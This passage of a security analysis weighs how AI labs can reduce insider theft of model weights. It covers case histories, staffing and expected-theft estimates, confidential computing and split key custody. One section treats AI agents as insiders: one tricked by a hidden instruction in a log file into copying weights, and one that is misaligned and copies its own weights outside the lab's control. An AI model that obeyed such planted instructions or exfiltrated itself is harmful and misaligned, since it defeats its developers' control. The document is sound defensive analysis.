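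Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, used contractors abroad to answer customers' questions. From December 2024, criminals bribed some of these support agents to copy customer records, including names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. Coinbase noticed some agents looking at records they didn't need and fired them, but it didn't learn the extent of the theft until May 2025, when the criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused to pay and reported that the theft affected 69,461 customers. It estimated the incident would cost it between $180 million and $400 million. In December 2025, police in the Indian city of Hyderabad arrested a former support agent.

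The agents couldn't take passwords or the keys to customers' money because their tools didn't show them, so the criminals had to use the stolen records to trick customers into sending money. A lab can also limit what outside staff can take by restricting their tools, but an administrator who controls a server's startup software is harder to restrict than someone who answers support tickets.

The data-labeling contractors who used Anthropic's models without permission in April 2026 likewise couldn't reach the most valuable files.

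Edward Snowden had much more access. He worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government, but was employed by contractors, first Dell and then Booz Allen Hamilton. As a systems administrator with a top-secret clearance, he could reach files far outside his own work. The House Intelligence Committee estimated that he took 1.5 million documents. He had left for Hong Kong before the NSA knew what was missing, and he identified himself publicly a few days after newspapers began publishing the documents in June 2013. Prosecutors charged him that month with theft and violating the Espionage Act, but he has lived in Russia since then and has never stood trial.

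The NSA's director responded to the leaks with a two-person rule for administrators and a plan to cut their number by about 90 percent, mostly through automation. The Defense Department's inspector general later found that the NSA couldn't show how many people had held privileged access before the leaks, because it had counted them in a spreadsheet it no longer had. A lab that wants to show that fewer people have access after it moves to its own site needs a reliable count from before the move.

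Another Booz Allen contractor, Harold Martin, took home about 50 terabytes of government data over roughly two decades before his arrest in 2016. Dozens of copies of a one-terabyte model would fit in the same space. A judge sentenced him to nine years. The NSA's vetting also failed with its own employees. Nghia Pho, who developed hacking tools for the agency, took classified material home for five years and was sentenced to five and a half years.

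### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China stole government email by forging logins. They had obtained a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's identity system uses to prove that someone has logged in. They used it to get into mailboxes at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary's, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. State Department staff discovered the intrusion through an alert they had written themselves, and the department told Microsoft. The alert used detailed logs that came only with a more expensive subscription.

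The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigates major incidents, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys after a replacement contributed to an outage. The key was for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made it work for business and government accounts too. Microsoft didn't know how the hackers got the key. Its leading theory involved an engineer's compromised account, which would mean the hackers used an employee's access without the employee's help.

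No customer could have prevented this by vetting the people at its data center, because the key was part of the operator's identity system and worked against customers who didn't know it existed. A lab that runs its own login and key systems would avoid that danger, but it would have to replace its own keys on time, which Microsoft failed to do despite its very large security staff.

### Breach statistics

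One of the largest annual studies of data breaches, published by the telecommunications company Verizon, divides the people responsible into outsiders, internal staff and partners. Internal staff include independent contractors, while partners include suppliers, hosting companies and outsourced IT support. A data center operator's technician would therefore count as a partner, but a technician the lab hired on an individual contract would count as internal staff.

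In the 2024 edition, which covered 10,626 breaches, outsiders were responsible for 65 percent and internal staff for 35 percent, leaving almost none for partners acting alone. This is weaker evidence than it appears that a company should worry about its own people more than its suppliers', because about 73 percent of the internal breaches were mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong address. Without those mistakes, internal staff were responsible for just over 9 percent of all breaches.

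Partners look much more important if we count every breach that went through them. In the 2025 edition, 30 percent of breaches involved a third party, twice the share of the year before. This includes flaws in a supplier's software and attacks that started with a supplier's systems, so the supplier's employees may have done nothing dishonest. These figures give a lab reason to worry more about an operator's deployment tools and stolen logins than about its technicians' honesty. They are consistent with the Microsoft case, in which there is no evidence that any employee meant to help.

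### Why these rates transfer poorly to model weights

Verizon counts breaches but doesn't know how many people could have committed one. At most companies, more employees than suppliers' staff have access to the data, so employees would commit more thefts even if each person were equally honest. A lab estimating its total risk from breach rates needs a rate per person, which these figures don't provide.

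Also, only a handful of labs hold the weights of the most capable models, while thousands of companies hold customer records, so even a long run without thefts proves little. None of the cases above involves a cloud operator's employee taking a customer's weights. Suppose ten labs had each gone five years without such a theft. If the true risk were 6 percent per lab per year, the chance of 50 lab-years without a theft would be 0.94 to the power of 50, or about 5 percent. That record would be fairly good evidence that the risk was below 6 percent, but a lab still wouldn't know whether it was 5 percent or nearly zero.

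That calculation assumes someone notices every theft. If only half are noticed, the same 50 years would be compatible with a risk of up to 12 percent. Copying weights leaves the original in place, and a thief who runs the copy in private gives the lab no reason to look for it. Companies often learn about stolen customer data because criminals sell it or demand a ransom, as they did at Coinbase. A state that stole weights to study them would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

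The attackers also differ. Most deliberate misuse in Verizon's data is for money, and much of it takes little skill. A government that wants a leading model's weights can offer an employee far more than Coinbase's agents received, and can wait years for a suitable person to get a job with access to them.

The known AI cases could also greatly overstate how often people steal model weights, because an employee who can steal documents unnoticed might still fail to steal much larger files. Ding took more than 2,000 pages. As plain text, at about 500 words a page, that is roughly 6 megabytes, which could be sent in about 15 hours even under RAND's example limit on outbound data. A one-terabyte model is about 170,000 times larger.

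### Whether employees are the greater danger

Ding and Li were both employees of the company whose secrets they took or, in Li's case, allegedly took. Two cases involving employees and none involving outside staff are very weak evidence that employees commit more of these thefts. Even if outside staff committed half of all thefts of AI secrets, there would be a one in four chance that both of these cases involved employees. The accusations against other former xAI employees add little, because they come from the same dispute and no court has tested them.

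Employees are also easier to catch. Google and xAI could search their own logs for what an engineer had done on a company laptop. A lab usually can't search an operator's logs in the same way, so it might never learn that an outside administrator had copied something. Source code and chip designs are mainly available to a lab's employees, but an operator's technician may work every day on servers that hold the lab's weights.

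It is also hard to separate the effect of a person's employer from the effect of their job in these cases. Ding and Li were engineers who knew what the files were worth and had somewhere to take them. Snowden was a contractor, but he could take so much because he was an administrator. Hiring the operator's technicians would not give them an engineer's knowledge of the model or a job offer from a rival, so the two thefts by engineers don't suggest that technicians become more dangerous when they join the lab's payroll. The thefts do give reason to doubt that a lab-controlled site removes the people most likely to steal, since the lab's own engineers keep their access whoever runs the data center.

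## Counting the staff a lab must employ and comparing the totals

A lab that takes over a data center also has to trust the people it hires to run it. To find out whether the total risk falls, the lab needs to know how many people it will hire and how likely each is to steal the weights.

### The jobs and the size of the staff

*Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations* (Van Loo, 2015) divides a data center's staff into facility, IT and security groups. The IT group includes hardware technicians and network and systems administrators. At an AI lab's site, the security group would need guards as well as people to monitor logins and network traffic. All three groups use contractors, for example to service generators or repair chips.

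An ordinary data center has around 50 full-time jobs, in more than 27 different positions, according to Microsoft. Large AI sites need many more. At Microsoft's first AI data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, nearly 550 full-time employees worked on site in June 2026, and the company expects about 800 once a second building next door is running (Microsoft, 2026). The 550 may include contractors, because an earlier forecast of about 500 for the same building covered both "employees and contractors" (Microsoft, 2025).

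Anthropic expected about 800 permanent jobs at its first Fluidstack sites, which is a similar scale. Not all of those people will work on servers. Microsoft's list of data center jobs includes training staff and building maintenance alongside IT operations, and Anthropic's 800 probably covers a similar mix. The figures may also be inflated, because companies announce job numbers partly to win local support.

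### How many people it takes to fill one post

A week has 168 hours, so a post staffed around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or 8.4 under a two-person rule. These figures don't allow for leave, sickness or training. Van Loo divides the hours of work in a year by the hours one person is actually available. Someone available for 1,760 of the 8,760 hours in a year covers about a fifth of them, so one post takes five people and a two-person post takes ten.

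Mission Critical Magazine, a trade publication for data center managers, also estimates that a site needs ten facility engineers. It recommends at least two on every shift, because much electrical work isn't safe to do alone. Nine engineers can cover the shifts, and a tenth fills in for the others. With a manager, a supervisor, two coordinators and an assistant, even the smallest site needs 15 facility staff. A lab with five small sites would need at least 75, while one larger site might need far fewer.

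The table shows how a few dozen posts can turn into hundreds of employees. The numbers of posts are invented.

| Job | Round-the-clock posts | People, at five per post |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | 20 | 100 |
| Facility engineers | 14 | 70 |
| Hardware technicians | 20 | 100 |
| Network and systems administrators | 10 | 50 |
| Security monitoring | 6 | 30 |
| Managers and other day staff | None | 50 |
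| Total | 70 | 400 |

With another 100 contractors, this site would have 500 people, the same as Microsoft's forecast for its first building in Mount Pleasant.

A lab could try to run the site with fewer staff, but Van Loo warns against leaving a data center without a qualified operator, because one fault often leads to others that the automatic systems can't correct. Putting two engineers on each shift can reduce the number of contractors, because the engineers have time to do maintenance that the site would otherwise contract out. Contractors also take up staff time, since someone has to escort them.

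Because of turnover, more people work at a site over a year than it has jobs. A survey by the Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centers, found that junior facility staff are the hardest to recruit and leave most often. If a fifth of the 400 employees left each year, the lab would have to hire 80 replacements, and each vacancy would give a foreign agency a chance to place someone there. The survey also found higher turnover at companies that rent out data center space than at companies that run data centers for their own use. This modestly favors a lab running its own data centers, if it can keep its staff as long as other companies that do so.

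### Who employs the staff at the labs' new sites

Job advertisements suggest that Anthropic plans to employ only a small share of the people at its new sites. *Lead, Data Center Security Delivery (Construction to Operations)* describes handing each finished campus to an "operating partner". The person hired must check that the partner's staff and guards are in place before the site opens. *Data Center Facility Operations Lead* describes a job overseeing outside companies that maintain the electrical and cooling equipment.

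The guards also work for outside companies. In November 2026 Anthropic advertised for someone to run physical security at its campuses in the northeastern United States (*Area Lead, Data Center Security Operations*, 2026). The lead has no direct reports, works through guard companies and site operators, and must track guard turnover and whether every post is filled. Outside companies also supply guards in the region covered by *Lead, Data Center Security Operations (North America)*, which includes sites Anthropic describes as its own.

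Fluidstack is hiring the technicians. Its *L1 Data Center Technician* in Abernathy, Texas, replaces server trays and cables, and needs only a high school diploma. It also advertises a similar contract job (*Data Center Technician*) in Buffalo, New York, and two places in Texas. Neither advertisement names the customer, but Anthropic wants its northeastern security lead to live near Buffalo or Rochester, so the Buffalo technicians may well work on Anthropic's machines.

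Anthropic seems to be keeping the most sensitive work in-house. *Data Center Security Engineer* (2026) describes an Anthropic team responsible for everything from the building up to a fully booted server, including firmware. The team is building software to decide when a server may join the cluster, go for repair or leave the site. If Anthropic's engineers control those decisions, these sites are closer than the published deals suggested to the arrangement in which a lab leases the building and runs the machines. But outside site operators still carry out the repairs, and Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that many of its rules depended on people following procedures rather than on technical controls.

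The division of work at OpenAI's sites is similar. Oracle runs the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, and in 2025 was hiring site leads and a physical security manager there (DatacenterDynamics). OpenAI itself hires some of the people who install the networks at its Stargate sites (*Datacenter Networking Technician, AI Compute Deployment*).

A lab may directly employ only a few dozen of the several hundred people who work at one of its data centers. This makes the site easier to staff, but most of the people the lab has to trust there are outsiders.

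### Expected thefts in a year

To compare two arrangements, the lab can put everyone who could steal the weights into groups of people with similar access. If group *g* has *n*₍g₎ people, and each has a chance *p*₍g₎ of stealing the weights in a given year, then

expected thefts per year = *n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*p*ₖ

The lab's researchers appear in this sum wherever the machines are. If their chance of stealing the weights stays the same, they cancel out of the comparison, and direct control helps only when

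site staff × their rate + remaining vendors × their rate < operator's staff × their rate

Nobody knows the real rates. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. The rates below are invented only to show how the comparison works.

Suppose that 150 people at a lab can reach the weights and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing them in a year. The lab rents a site where 1,000 of the operator's staff and contractors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. It is considering running its own site instead, where 400 employees would each have a 1 in 5,000 chance and 100 vend, staff would each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The site employees have a higher chance than the operator's people because they all work around the lab's model and know what it is worth, while many of the operator's people mostly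 look after other customers' machines.

| Arrangement | People | Lab's existing staff | New site staff | Vendors | Operator's staff | Expected thefts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented site | 1,150 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Own site | 650 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Own site, with vetting that halves the site staff's rate | 650 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Own site without that vetting, plus a copy in the cloud | 1,650 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

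Moving to its own site cuts the number of people the lab must trust by 43 percent but cuts the expected thefts by only 4 percent. That gain disappears if the site staff's theft rate is about 1 in 4,400 instead of 1 in 5,000. At 1 in 4,000, the site staff would add 0.10 expected thefts and the total would rise to 0.26, slightly worse than renting.

Vetting makes a much bigger difference than the move itself, but a lab that hires hundreds of people in a hurry might not halve the rate. Large numbers have also been a problem for American security clearances, which 5.1 million people held in 2014. According to Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, agencies often resort to less reliable vetting when more people need clearances. Hiring more people can therefore also raise the rate per person.

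Some applicants backed by a foreign state have used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote IT jobs, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). This works better for someone applying to be a remote administrator than for someone applying to be a technician who must work on site.

Keeping a copy in the cloud is the worst arrangement in the table. Even with the vetting, its total would be 0.30, higher than the total for the rented site alone.

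An expected 0.25 thefts a year means about a 22 percent chance of at least one theft in a year, if thefts are independent. This estimate may be far too high. Dividing every rate by ten would also divide every total by ten, leaving the arrangements in the same order. The order can change if only some of the rates are wrong.

### Why the lab's own researchers can dominate the total

At the rented site in the example, 150 people at the lab account for 60 percent of the expected thefts, and 1,000 people at the operator account for the other 40 percent. If the lab could run its own site with no staff or vendors, expected thefts would still total 0.15. With the vetted site staff, the share from those 150 people rises to 75 percent.

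The lab could get the same benefit without moving by cutting the number of its own people who can reach the weights from 150 to 100. That would prevent 0.05 thefts a year, as many as building the site and vetting its staff. The lab could also keep all 150 researchers but let 100 of them use the weights only through a channel that restricts output, as RAND recommends. If that lowered those 100 researchers' rate of theft to 1 in 10,000, the total at the rented site would fall from 0.25 to 0.16 thefts a year.

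These results depend heavily on the 1 in 1,000 rate for researchers, which is ten times the operator's rate because researchers have more direct access and know the model. If the lab's people were as trustworthy as the operator's, at 1 in 10,000, they would add only 0.015, and moving to a vetted site would cut the total from 0.115 to 0.065, or 43 percent. A lab that has already restricted its own staff therefore gains proportionally more from replacing the operator's staff.

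A site can also change what the researchers can do. If controlling the network let the lab limit outgoing data more strictly, and this cut the researchers' rate of theft by a fifth, it would prevent 0.03 thefts a year. In the example, that is three times as many as the lab prevents by replacing the operator's staff with its own unvetted employees. Not all of this reduction would be due to the new site, because as a tenant the lab could arrange some of the same limits.

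### When extra guards and witnesses help

Each new guard protects against other people but could also help a thief. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) examines why adding guards at nuclear sites can make them less secure. A new guard may be an insider, guards may pay less attention if they expect a colleague to notice a problem, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. Sagan acknowledged that these risks are a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, but don't prove that more guards do harm.

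In the example, staffing one more post around the clock takes five guards. At the site staff's average rate of 1 theft a year per 5,000 people, they add an expected 0.001 thefts a year. The other site staff add 0.08, so the post must prevent roughly 1.25 percent of their thefts to offset the risk it adds. The first guard at the door of a server hall almost certainly does that, but a fourth at the same door might not.

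A two-person rule also increases the number of people a lab must trust. Suppose a job takes five people to cover when they work alone, and each has a chance *p* of attempting a theft in a year. If every attempt succeeds, the expected number of thefts is 5*p*. With two people always present, the job takes ten people, and the expected number of attempts is 10*p*. If the second person fails to stop a fraction *c* of these, the expected number of successful thefts is 10*pc*. The rule therefore reduces thefts only if the second person stops more than half of the attempts. A trained witness who has to approve each step should stop far more than half. Someone looking at a phone across the room might not, although their presence could still deter a nervous thief.

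### What the calculation leaves out

The sum treats each theft as the work of one person, but a guard and a technician might together do what neither could do alone. The 1,000 people at the operator could form about 500,000 pairs, while the 500 staff and vendors at the lab's own site could form about 125,000. A smaller site therefore has disproportionately fewer possible conspiracies, an advantage that the sum misses. But the people at the lab's site may find it easier to conspire because they see each other every day. At a rented site, the guard may work for the landlord and the technician for the operator, and the two may never have spoken.

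At a rented site, no single manager is in charge of the lab's researchers, the operator's administrators and the landlord's guards. If the lab employs all three groups, one executive may have authority over everyone who is supposed to stop a theft. A thief who recruited or convincingly impersonated that executive could get past several safeguards at once. The lab can reduce this risk by having its guards and administrators report to different executives, neither of whom can overrule the other.

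The risk of stolen logins depends more on the number of accounts than on anyone's honesty. An administrator may have several accounts, and deployment tools have accounts that belong to no particular person. The lab could add accounts to its total as a separate group. If 200 accounts could reach the weights and each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being taken over by thieves in a year, they would add 0.10 expected thefts a year, as much as all the operator's staff in the example. When a lab takes over the management plane, it removes the operator's accounts and creates its own, so whether this risk falls depends on which company protects its logins better.

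### AI agents as insiders

The calculation also doesn't include AI agents, which labs and operators increasingly use for administrative work. US government definitions of an insider are based on authorized access to resources such as networks and facilities. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that AI models now have such access. For example, agents that Defense Department staff create on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, may work with some sensitive unclassified information.

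An agent with an administrator's permissions could copy the weights if someone tricked it with an instruction hidden in a log file or support ticket. It could also try to copy its own weights to a machine outside the lab's control if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers didn't intend. Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned or compromised models "a distinct form of insider threat". They think the defenses against foreign states would also stop much of what such a model might try, but the March version of their standard has no measures specifically for this threat.

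Counting agents like employees would be misleading, because an instruction that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others. The risks from 500 copies at a site are therefore not independent, and having only 50 might be no safer. It makes more sense to treat all the copies with the same permissions as one group and estimate the chance that any of them takes part in a theft that year.

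Agents can also make a site look safer than it is. Suppose they replace 100 of the 400 site employees in the example, which removes 0.02 expected thefts a year. If there is a 1 in 50 chance each year that someone uses the agents to steal the weights, that adds 0.02 back, so the lab would have 100 fewer people to trust but the same risk of theft.

A lab that runs its own data center has more control over the AI agents that work there. An outside operator might use a model from one of the lab's competitors for its administrative work, and the lab would also have to trust that model's developer. At its own site, the lab can choose the model, limit each agent to one server at a time, and require a person to approve any change to firmware or startup software. If a second agent running on the same model gives the approval instead, one trick might work on both.

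## Keeping an outside operator while denying it access to the weights

A lab can avoid trusting an operator's staff with its weights without hiring hundreds of people to replace them. It can use machines designed so that the people who run them can't read what is in memory. If this works, the size of the operator's workforce hardly matters, because a dishonest administrator could turn the servers off but couldn't copy the weights.

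### Amazon's Nitro system

On an older cloud server, the operator's own software shares the main processor with the customer's programs and has power over them. In 2017, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, launched the Nitro system, which moves most of that software onto separate cards that handle storage and networking. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that the cards usually share a case and a power supply with the server's main board but are physically separate from it. A security chip blocks unauthorized changes to the firmware. The only operator software left on the main processor is a small hypervisor, the program that divides one server among several customers, and it has no login.

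AWS claims that no person or system can log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory. Maintenance staff must use a fixed set of commands, which Amazon logs and which give no access to customer data. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) adds that Amazon's service terms include these restrictions and that the design also covers AI chips.

Amazon paid the security firm NCC Group to review the design. The resulting report, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), assessed seven of Amazon's claims and found no gap in the design that would undermine them. Redford and Kuan examined the maintenance commands, the permissions of operators and developers, and how Amazon writes and installs the software. One claim is that servers run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly. If that is true, an administrator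 can't quietly change a server's startup software. Redford and Kuan also found that permissions expire quickly, quotas limit how many servers one person can affect, and the design has no emergency procedure for bypassing the controls.

The reviewers based their findings on documents and interviews with Nitro's engineers, and did no hands-on tests. They did not evaluate the hypervisor, the firmware, the cards or the physical security of the data centers. They said they could not confirm that Amazon had built Nitro as designed, or rule out that Amazon would later change its policy by choice or under compulsion. The review is therefore good evidence that Amazon designed Nitro to keep its staff out, but weaker evidence that Nitro does so. It provides no evidence about what a technician could do by opening a server.

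Amazon has since addressed part of what NCC Group left out. In 2026 it launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, which isolates customers' virtual machines (servers simulated in software) from each other. Wilson reports that a machine-checked proof of 330,000 lines shows the engine allows no unauthorized flow of information between these machines. But the proof covers software, and tampering with the hardware could break its assumptions.

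A lab that relies on Nitro still has to trust Amazon as a company, since Amazon designs the cards, signs their software and guards the buildings. One administrator acting alone may have little power, but the people who approve new versions of Nitro could together remove the restriction, so Nitro is less reassuring to a lab that worries, as Habryka did, about a theft backed by a cloud company's executives.

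### How confidential computing protects the weights

Confidential computing can give the lab more control, because the lab can decide which programs receive the key to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the paper that Habryka cited in his dispute with Anthropic, describes how this could work for a model running on another company's servers. Pattern Labs is an AI security company. In outline:

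1. The lab encrypts the weights and puts the file in the operator's storage. Anyone who copies the file without the key gets unreadable data.
2. The operator's server sets up a protected area of memory that even the server's own operating system can't read. A small program called a loader runs there. The loader isn't secret and contains no keys.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the loader and the software beneath it, and signs the fingerprint with a key that only the hardware has. This signed statement, called an attestation, also includes a one-time public key from the protected area.
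4. A key store checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. If they match, it uses the one-time key to encrypt the key to the weights and sends the result back. Only that protected area can open it.
5. The loader decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model.

An administrator who altered the startup software would change the fingerprint, and the key store would then refuse to send the key.

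The AI chip needs protection too. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how Nvidia does this in those two generations of chips. Each chip has an identity key fused into it and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A protected virtual machine on the server's main Intel or AMD processor checks the chip's identity and agrees on a session key with it, and the two then encrypt everything they send each other. The chip also blocks the server's second, always-on computer from customer data and gives it only basic readings about the chip's health, which removes one of the management plane's most dangerous powers.

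Chips from the older Hopper generation exchange data unencrypted when they work together in one server. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, but one protected virtual machine can include at most eight chips. A model spread over several servers therefore needs further protection for the connections between them, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic left out of their design.

The loader can read the weights, so the lab also has to trust whoever writes and compiles it. If the operator compiles it, the lab can't be sure that the operator hasn't added a hidden function. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the lab and the operator each compile the same source code and compare the results. The lab must also remove any loader it finds to be flawed from the list of approved programs, or a thief could run that version and use the flaw to reach the weights. Still, one loader can serve many models and may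 rarely need changes, so checking it is much easier than vetting an operator's whole staff.

Confidential computing makes repairs harder. Nvidia's chips turn off debugging and performance measurements in this mode, and the operator's support engineers can't look at a crashed program's memory. During a long outage, a lab might be tempted to turn debugging back on. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the weights can be decrypted while debugging is on, someone can probably decrypt them outside the protected area too.

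It isn't publicly known how much of this design Anthropic uses. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system of this kind, notes that Anthropic's paper gave only a high-level overview and no software that others could deploy. Labs have a commercial reason to build such systems. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says the same protected area can hide users' conversations from the company that runs the service, so a lab that pays for privacy could also get better protection for its weights.

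### What current chips don't protect against

Thiergart and colleagues note in the SL5 Standard that Blackwell relies on the main processor both to isolate its memory and to verify its code. A flaw in an Intel or AMD processor could therefore expose weights on an Nvidia chip. They want future AI chips to block access on their own, even if a thief controls the rest of the server, and cite a 2024 research design that works without the main processor's protection. They also warn that a thief could extract data by combining several individually authorized operations, and that current products have no defense against this. Labs have to request such features while a chip is still being designed.

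The SL5 Standard also states that commercial threat models, which define the attacks a product should resist, exclude physical attacks. This is only partly true of Nvidia, whose white paper covers "basic" physical attacks and excludes "sophisticated" ones. But Nvidia's protection depends on an Intel or AMD processor, and those companies exclude physical attacks on a running server's memory, so a lab that uses the chips together cannot count on protection against those attacks.

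Security researchers showed in 2025 and 2026 that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections on the Intel, AMD and Nvidia products they studied. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope, and told a reporter that a full fix would involve significant cost trade-offs (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*). AMD had no plans for a fix, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported no evidence that anyone had used the newest attack outside research. AMD told Goodin that modern data centers have other layers of security, and Nvidia said that physical controls reduce the risk.

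All three vendors are in effect leaving physical attacks to whoever guards the servers. Goodin describes the big clouds' physical protections as extremely robust, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) also considers machines in tightly guarded data centers harder to attack. However, an attestation doesn't show where a server is. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin that a customer can't tell a reputable facility from "an attacker's basement". *TEE Anchor* proposes that organizations vouch for particular machines. This would help against a server in a basement, but a lab that takes an operator's word is again trusting that operator's guards and technicians. A lab with its own site could vouch for the machines there itself.

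RAND's top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, call for confidential computing that withstands physical attacks, so the products in these studies don't meet that requirement for either level. Goodin listed Anthropic among organizations with misleading or unclear claims about physical protection. But the words he quoted also appear in Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs, where they describe RAND's requirement, and the paper separately lists physical attacks as a risk.

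### Split custody of the machines and the keys

Encrypting the weights doesn't protect them from an operator that can also get the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the key store.

| Where the key store runs | Who could misuse it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own key service | The operator, or anyone who takes over the lab's cloud account | None to set up, but no split custody |
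| A machine that the lab controls elsewhere | The lab's key staff | Building it securely and checking attestations correctly |
| Inside the protected area | Nobody, if the hardware and the code have no flaws | Keeping the key when the protected area shuts down |

The operator's key service is the most convenient option, but the operator can bypass rules that only its own software enforces. A thief who takes over the lab's administrator account could also find the encrypted weights in storage, change the key's rules to allow themselves access, and decrypt the file without breaking any encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's top two security levels as effectively requiring the key store to be inside the protected area.

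Split custody is simplest when the lab keeps the encryption keys in a key store that it runs outside the operator's facilities. A dishonest administrator at the operator can then copy only encrypted data. To prevent the lab employees who manage the keys from taking the weights on their own, the lab must also make sure they can't download the encrypted file. This takes extra work because the file is normally in a storage account that the lab controls. The lab could ask the operator to block large downloads unless people at both companies approve them.

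Suppose that in a given year there is a 10 percent chance that someone at the operator is willing to steal the weights, and a 1 percent chance that someone on the lab's key staff is. If these are independent, the chance that both companies have such a person in the same year is 0.1 percent, and the two would still have to find each other.

Direct control can remove this advantage by putting the machines and the keys under one management. If one executive has authority over both, a 0.2 percent chance each year that this person is dishonest or successfully impersonated is alone twice the risk of collusion between the two companies. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a lab that runs its own site might still want another organization to hold the keys.

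A lab can also divide a key among its own people. Thiergart and colleagues suggest such "split-knowledge" methods for enforcing two-person approval of operations on protected weights. In the simplest version, the lab takes a key *K*, generates a random string of bits *A* of the same length, and computes

*B* = *K* ⊕ *A*

where ⊕ means flipping each bit of *K* wherever *A* has a 1. One person keeps *A* and another keeps *B*. Together they can recover *K*, but either string alone fits every possible key equally well and so reveals nothing. Both people would still work for the same company, so this protects against one dishonest employee better than against an executive who can give orders to both.

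Another company can check the attestations, so a customer doesn't have to rely on the cloud operator's claims about what is running. Intel does this for a confidential service sold by the AI company Cohere, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. If Intel also made the processor, though, it is vouching for its own hardware.

### Why an operator may not need the keys

Split custody offers less protection while the model is running. The key has to reach the operator's server, and the decrypted weights then stay in the chips' memory while the model is in use. An operator that can defeat the hardware protections can take the weights without help from anyone at the lab. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key store offline except when the weights need decrypting. This protects a model that the lab seldom runs, but does little for one that serves customers continuously.

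Even so, split custody protects the stored copies, and confidential computing makes theft much harder for most of the operator's people. A physical attack requires someone with unusual skills to work on a particular server, where a guard or camera might catch them. An administrator in another city can't do this, nor can a thief who has only taken over a deployment tool. The remaining risk comes mainly from people who can touch the servers or let someone in who can.

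An operator whose executives backed the theft would face fewer obstacles. Goodin also notes that it isn't clear whether a government could compel a cloud provider to attack its customers' protections. If a lab thinks either scenario is likely, it has a strong reason to control who can physically reach its servers.

### Using technical exclusion at a lab-controlled site

Technical exclusion and direct control are weak against different people, so a lab can gain by using both.

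| Who | Direct control alone | Outside operator with confidential computing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote administrators | The lab's own, able to reach the weights | The operator's, mostly shut out | The lab's own, mostly shut out |
| Technicians at the servers | The lab can vet and watch them | The operator vets them; a physical attack may work | The lab can vet and watch them; a theft needs a physical attack |
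| Key staff | The lab's own, under the same management as the site | The lab's own, separate from the machines | Separate only if the lab arranges it |
| Chip and firmware makers | Still trusted | Still trusted, and also vouch for the hardware | Still trusted, and also vouch for the hardware |

Confidential computing restricts the lab's own site staff as well as an operator's. In the earlier example with invented rates, the rented site had 0.25 expected thefts a year and the lab's own site had 0.24. Suppose confidential computing cut the theft rate of everyone except the lab's existing staff by 90 percent. The totals would fall to 0.16 and 0.159, so it would make almost no difference who ran the site. If it cut the rate by only 70 percent at the rented site, because the lab couldn't watch the technicians there, that site's total would be 0.18, and the lab's own site, at 0.159, would have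 a clearer advantage.

At least 83 percent of the remaining risk in each case comes from the lab's existing staff. The technology could restrain them too. Wilson includes "your own administrators" among the people a customer might want protection from, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a lab with a dangerous model might keep the weights closed to everyone, including itself, from the start of training. But their design covers only the running of a finished model. Unencrypted weights are normally in the lab's own storage when training ends, so encrypting them only before sending them to a cloud does not restrain the lab's own researchers. To do that, the lab would have to destroy the unencrypted copies, or train the model inside a protected area, which is harder.

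The technical barriers that keep an operator from the weights can also be used outside a cloud company's building. Amazon supplies Nitro-based hardware for customers' own facilities, according to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*. A lab could guard this hardware itself, but Amazon would still design it and sign its software.

Running its own data center gives a lab direct control only at that site, while it can require confidential computing wherever it sends a model. That is a major advantage if the lab uses several clouds. But it has to check each kind of chip separately, because strong protection on one kind doesn't protect a copy running on another.

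## Checking that fewer people can reach the weights

When a lab's contract with an operator ends, the operator's staff are no longer allowed to administer the servers, but they still can until someone closes their accounts, deactivates their badges and cuts their network connections. Anyone judging a completed move should therefore check what people can still reach rather than rely on the contract.

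### The checks in order

The first step is to list every copy of the weights, because anyone who can reach a missed copy will be left out of the count. A search by file name or digital fingerprint can miss a compressed copy, which has a different fingerprint, so it helps to also search all storage for unusually large files or groups of files, down to a tenth of the model's size. The key system's logs record requests to decrypt the weights, which helps identify the machines that have held them. Checkpoints, the versions saved during training so that a run can restart after a fault, are easy to overlook. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that each one is a portable copy of the model, and recommends strong access controls wherever labs store them.

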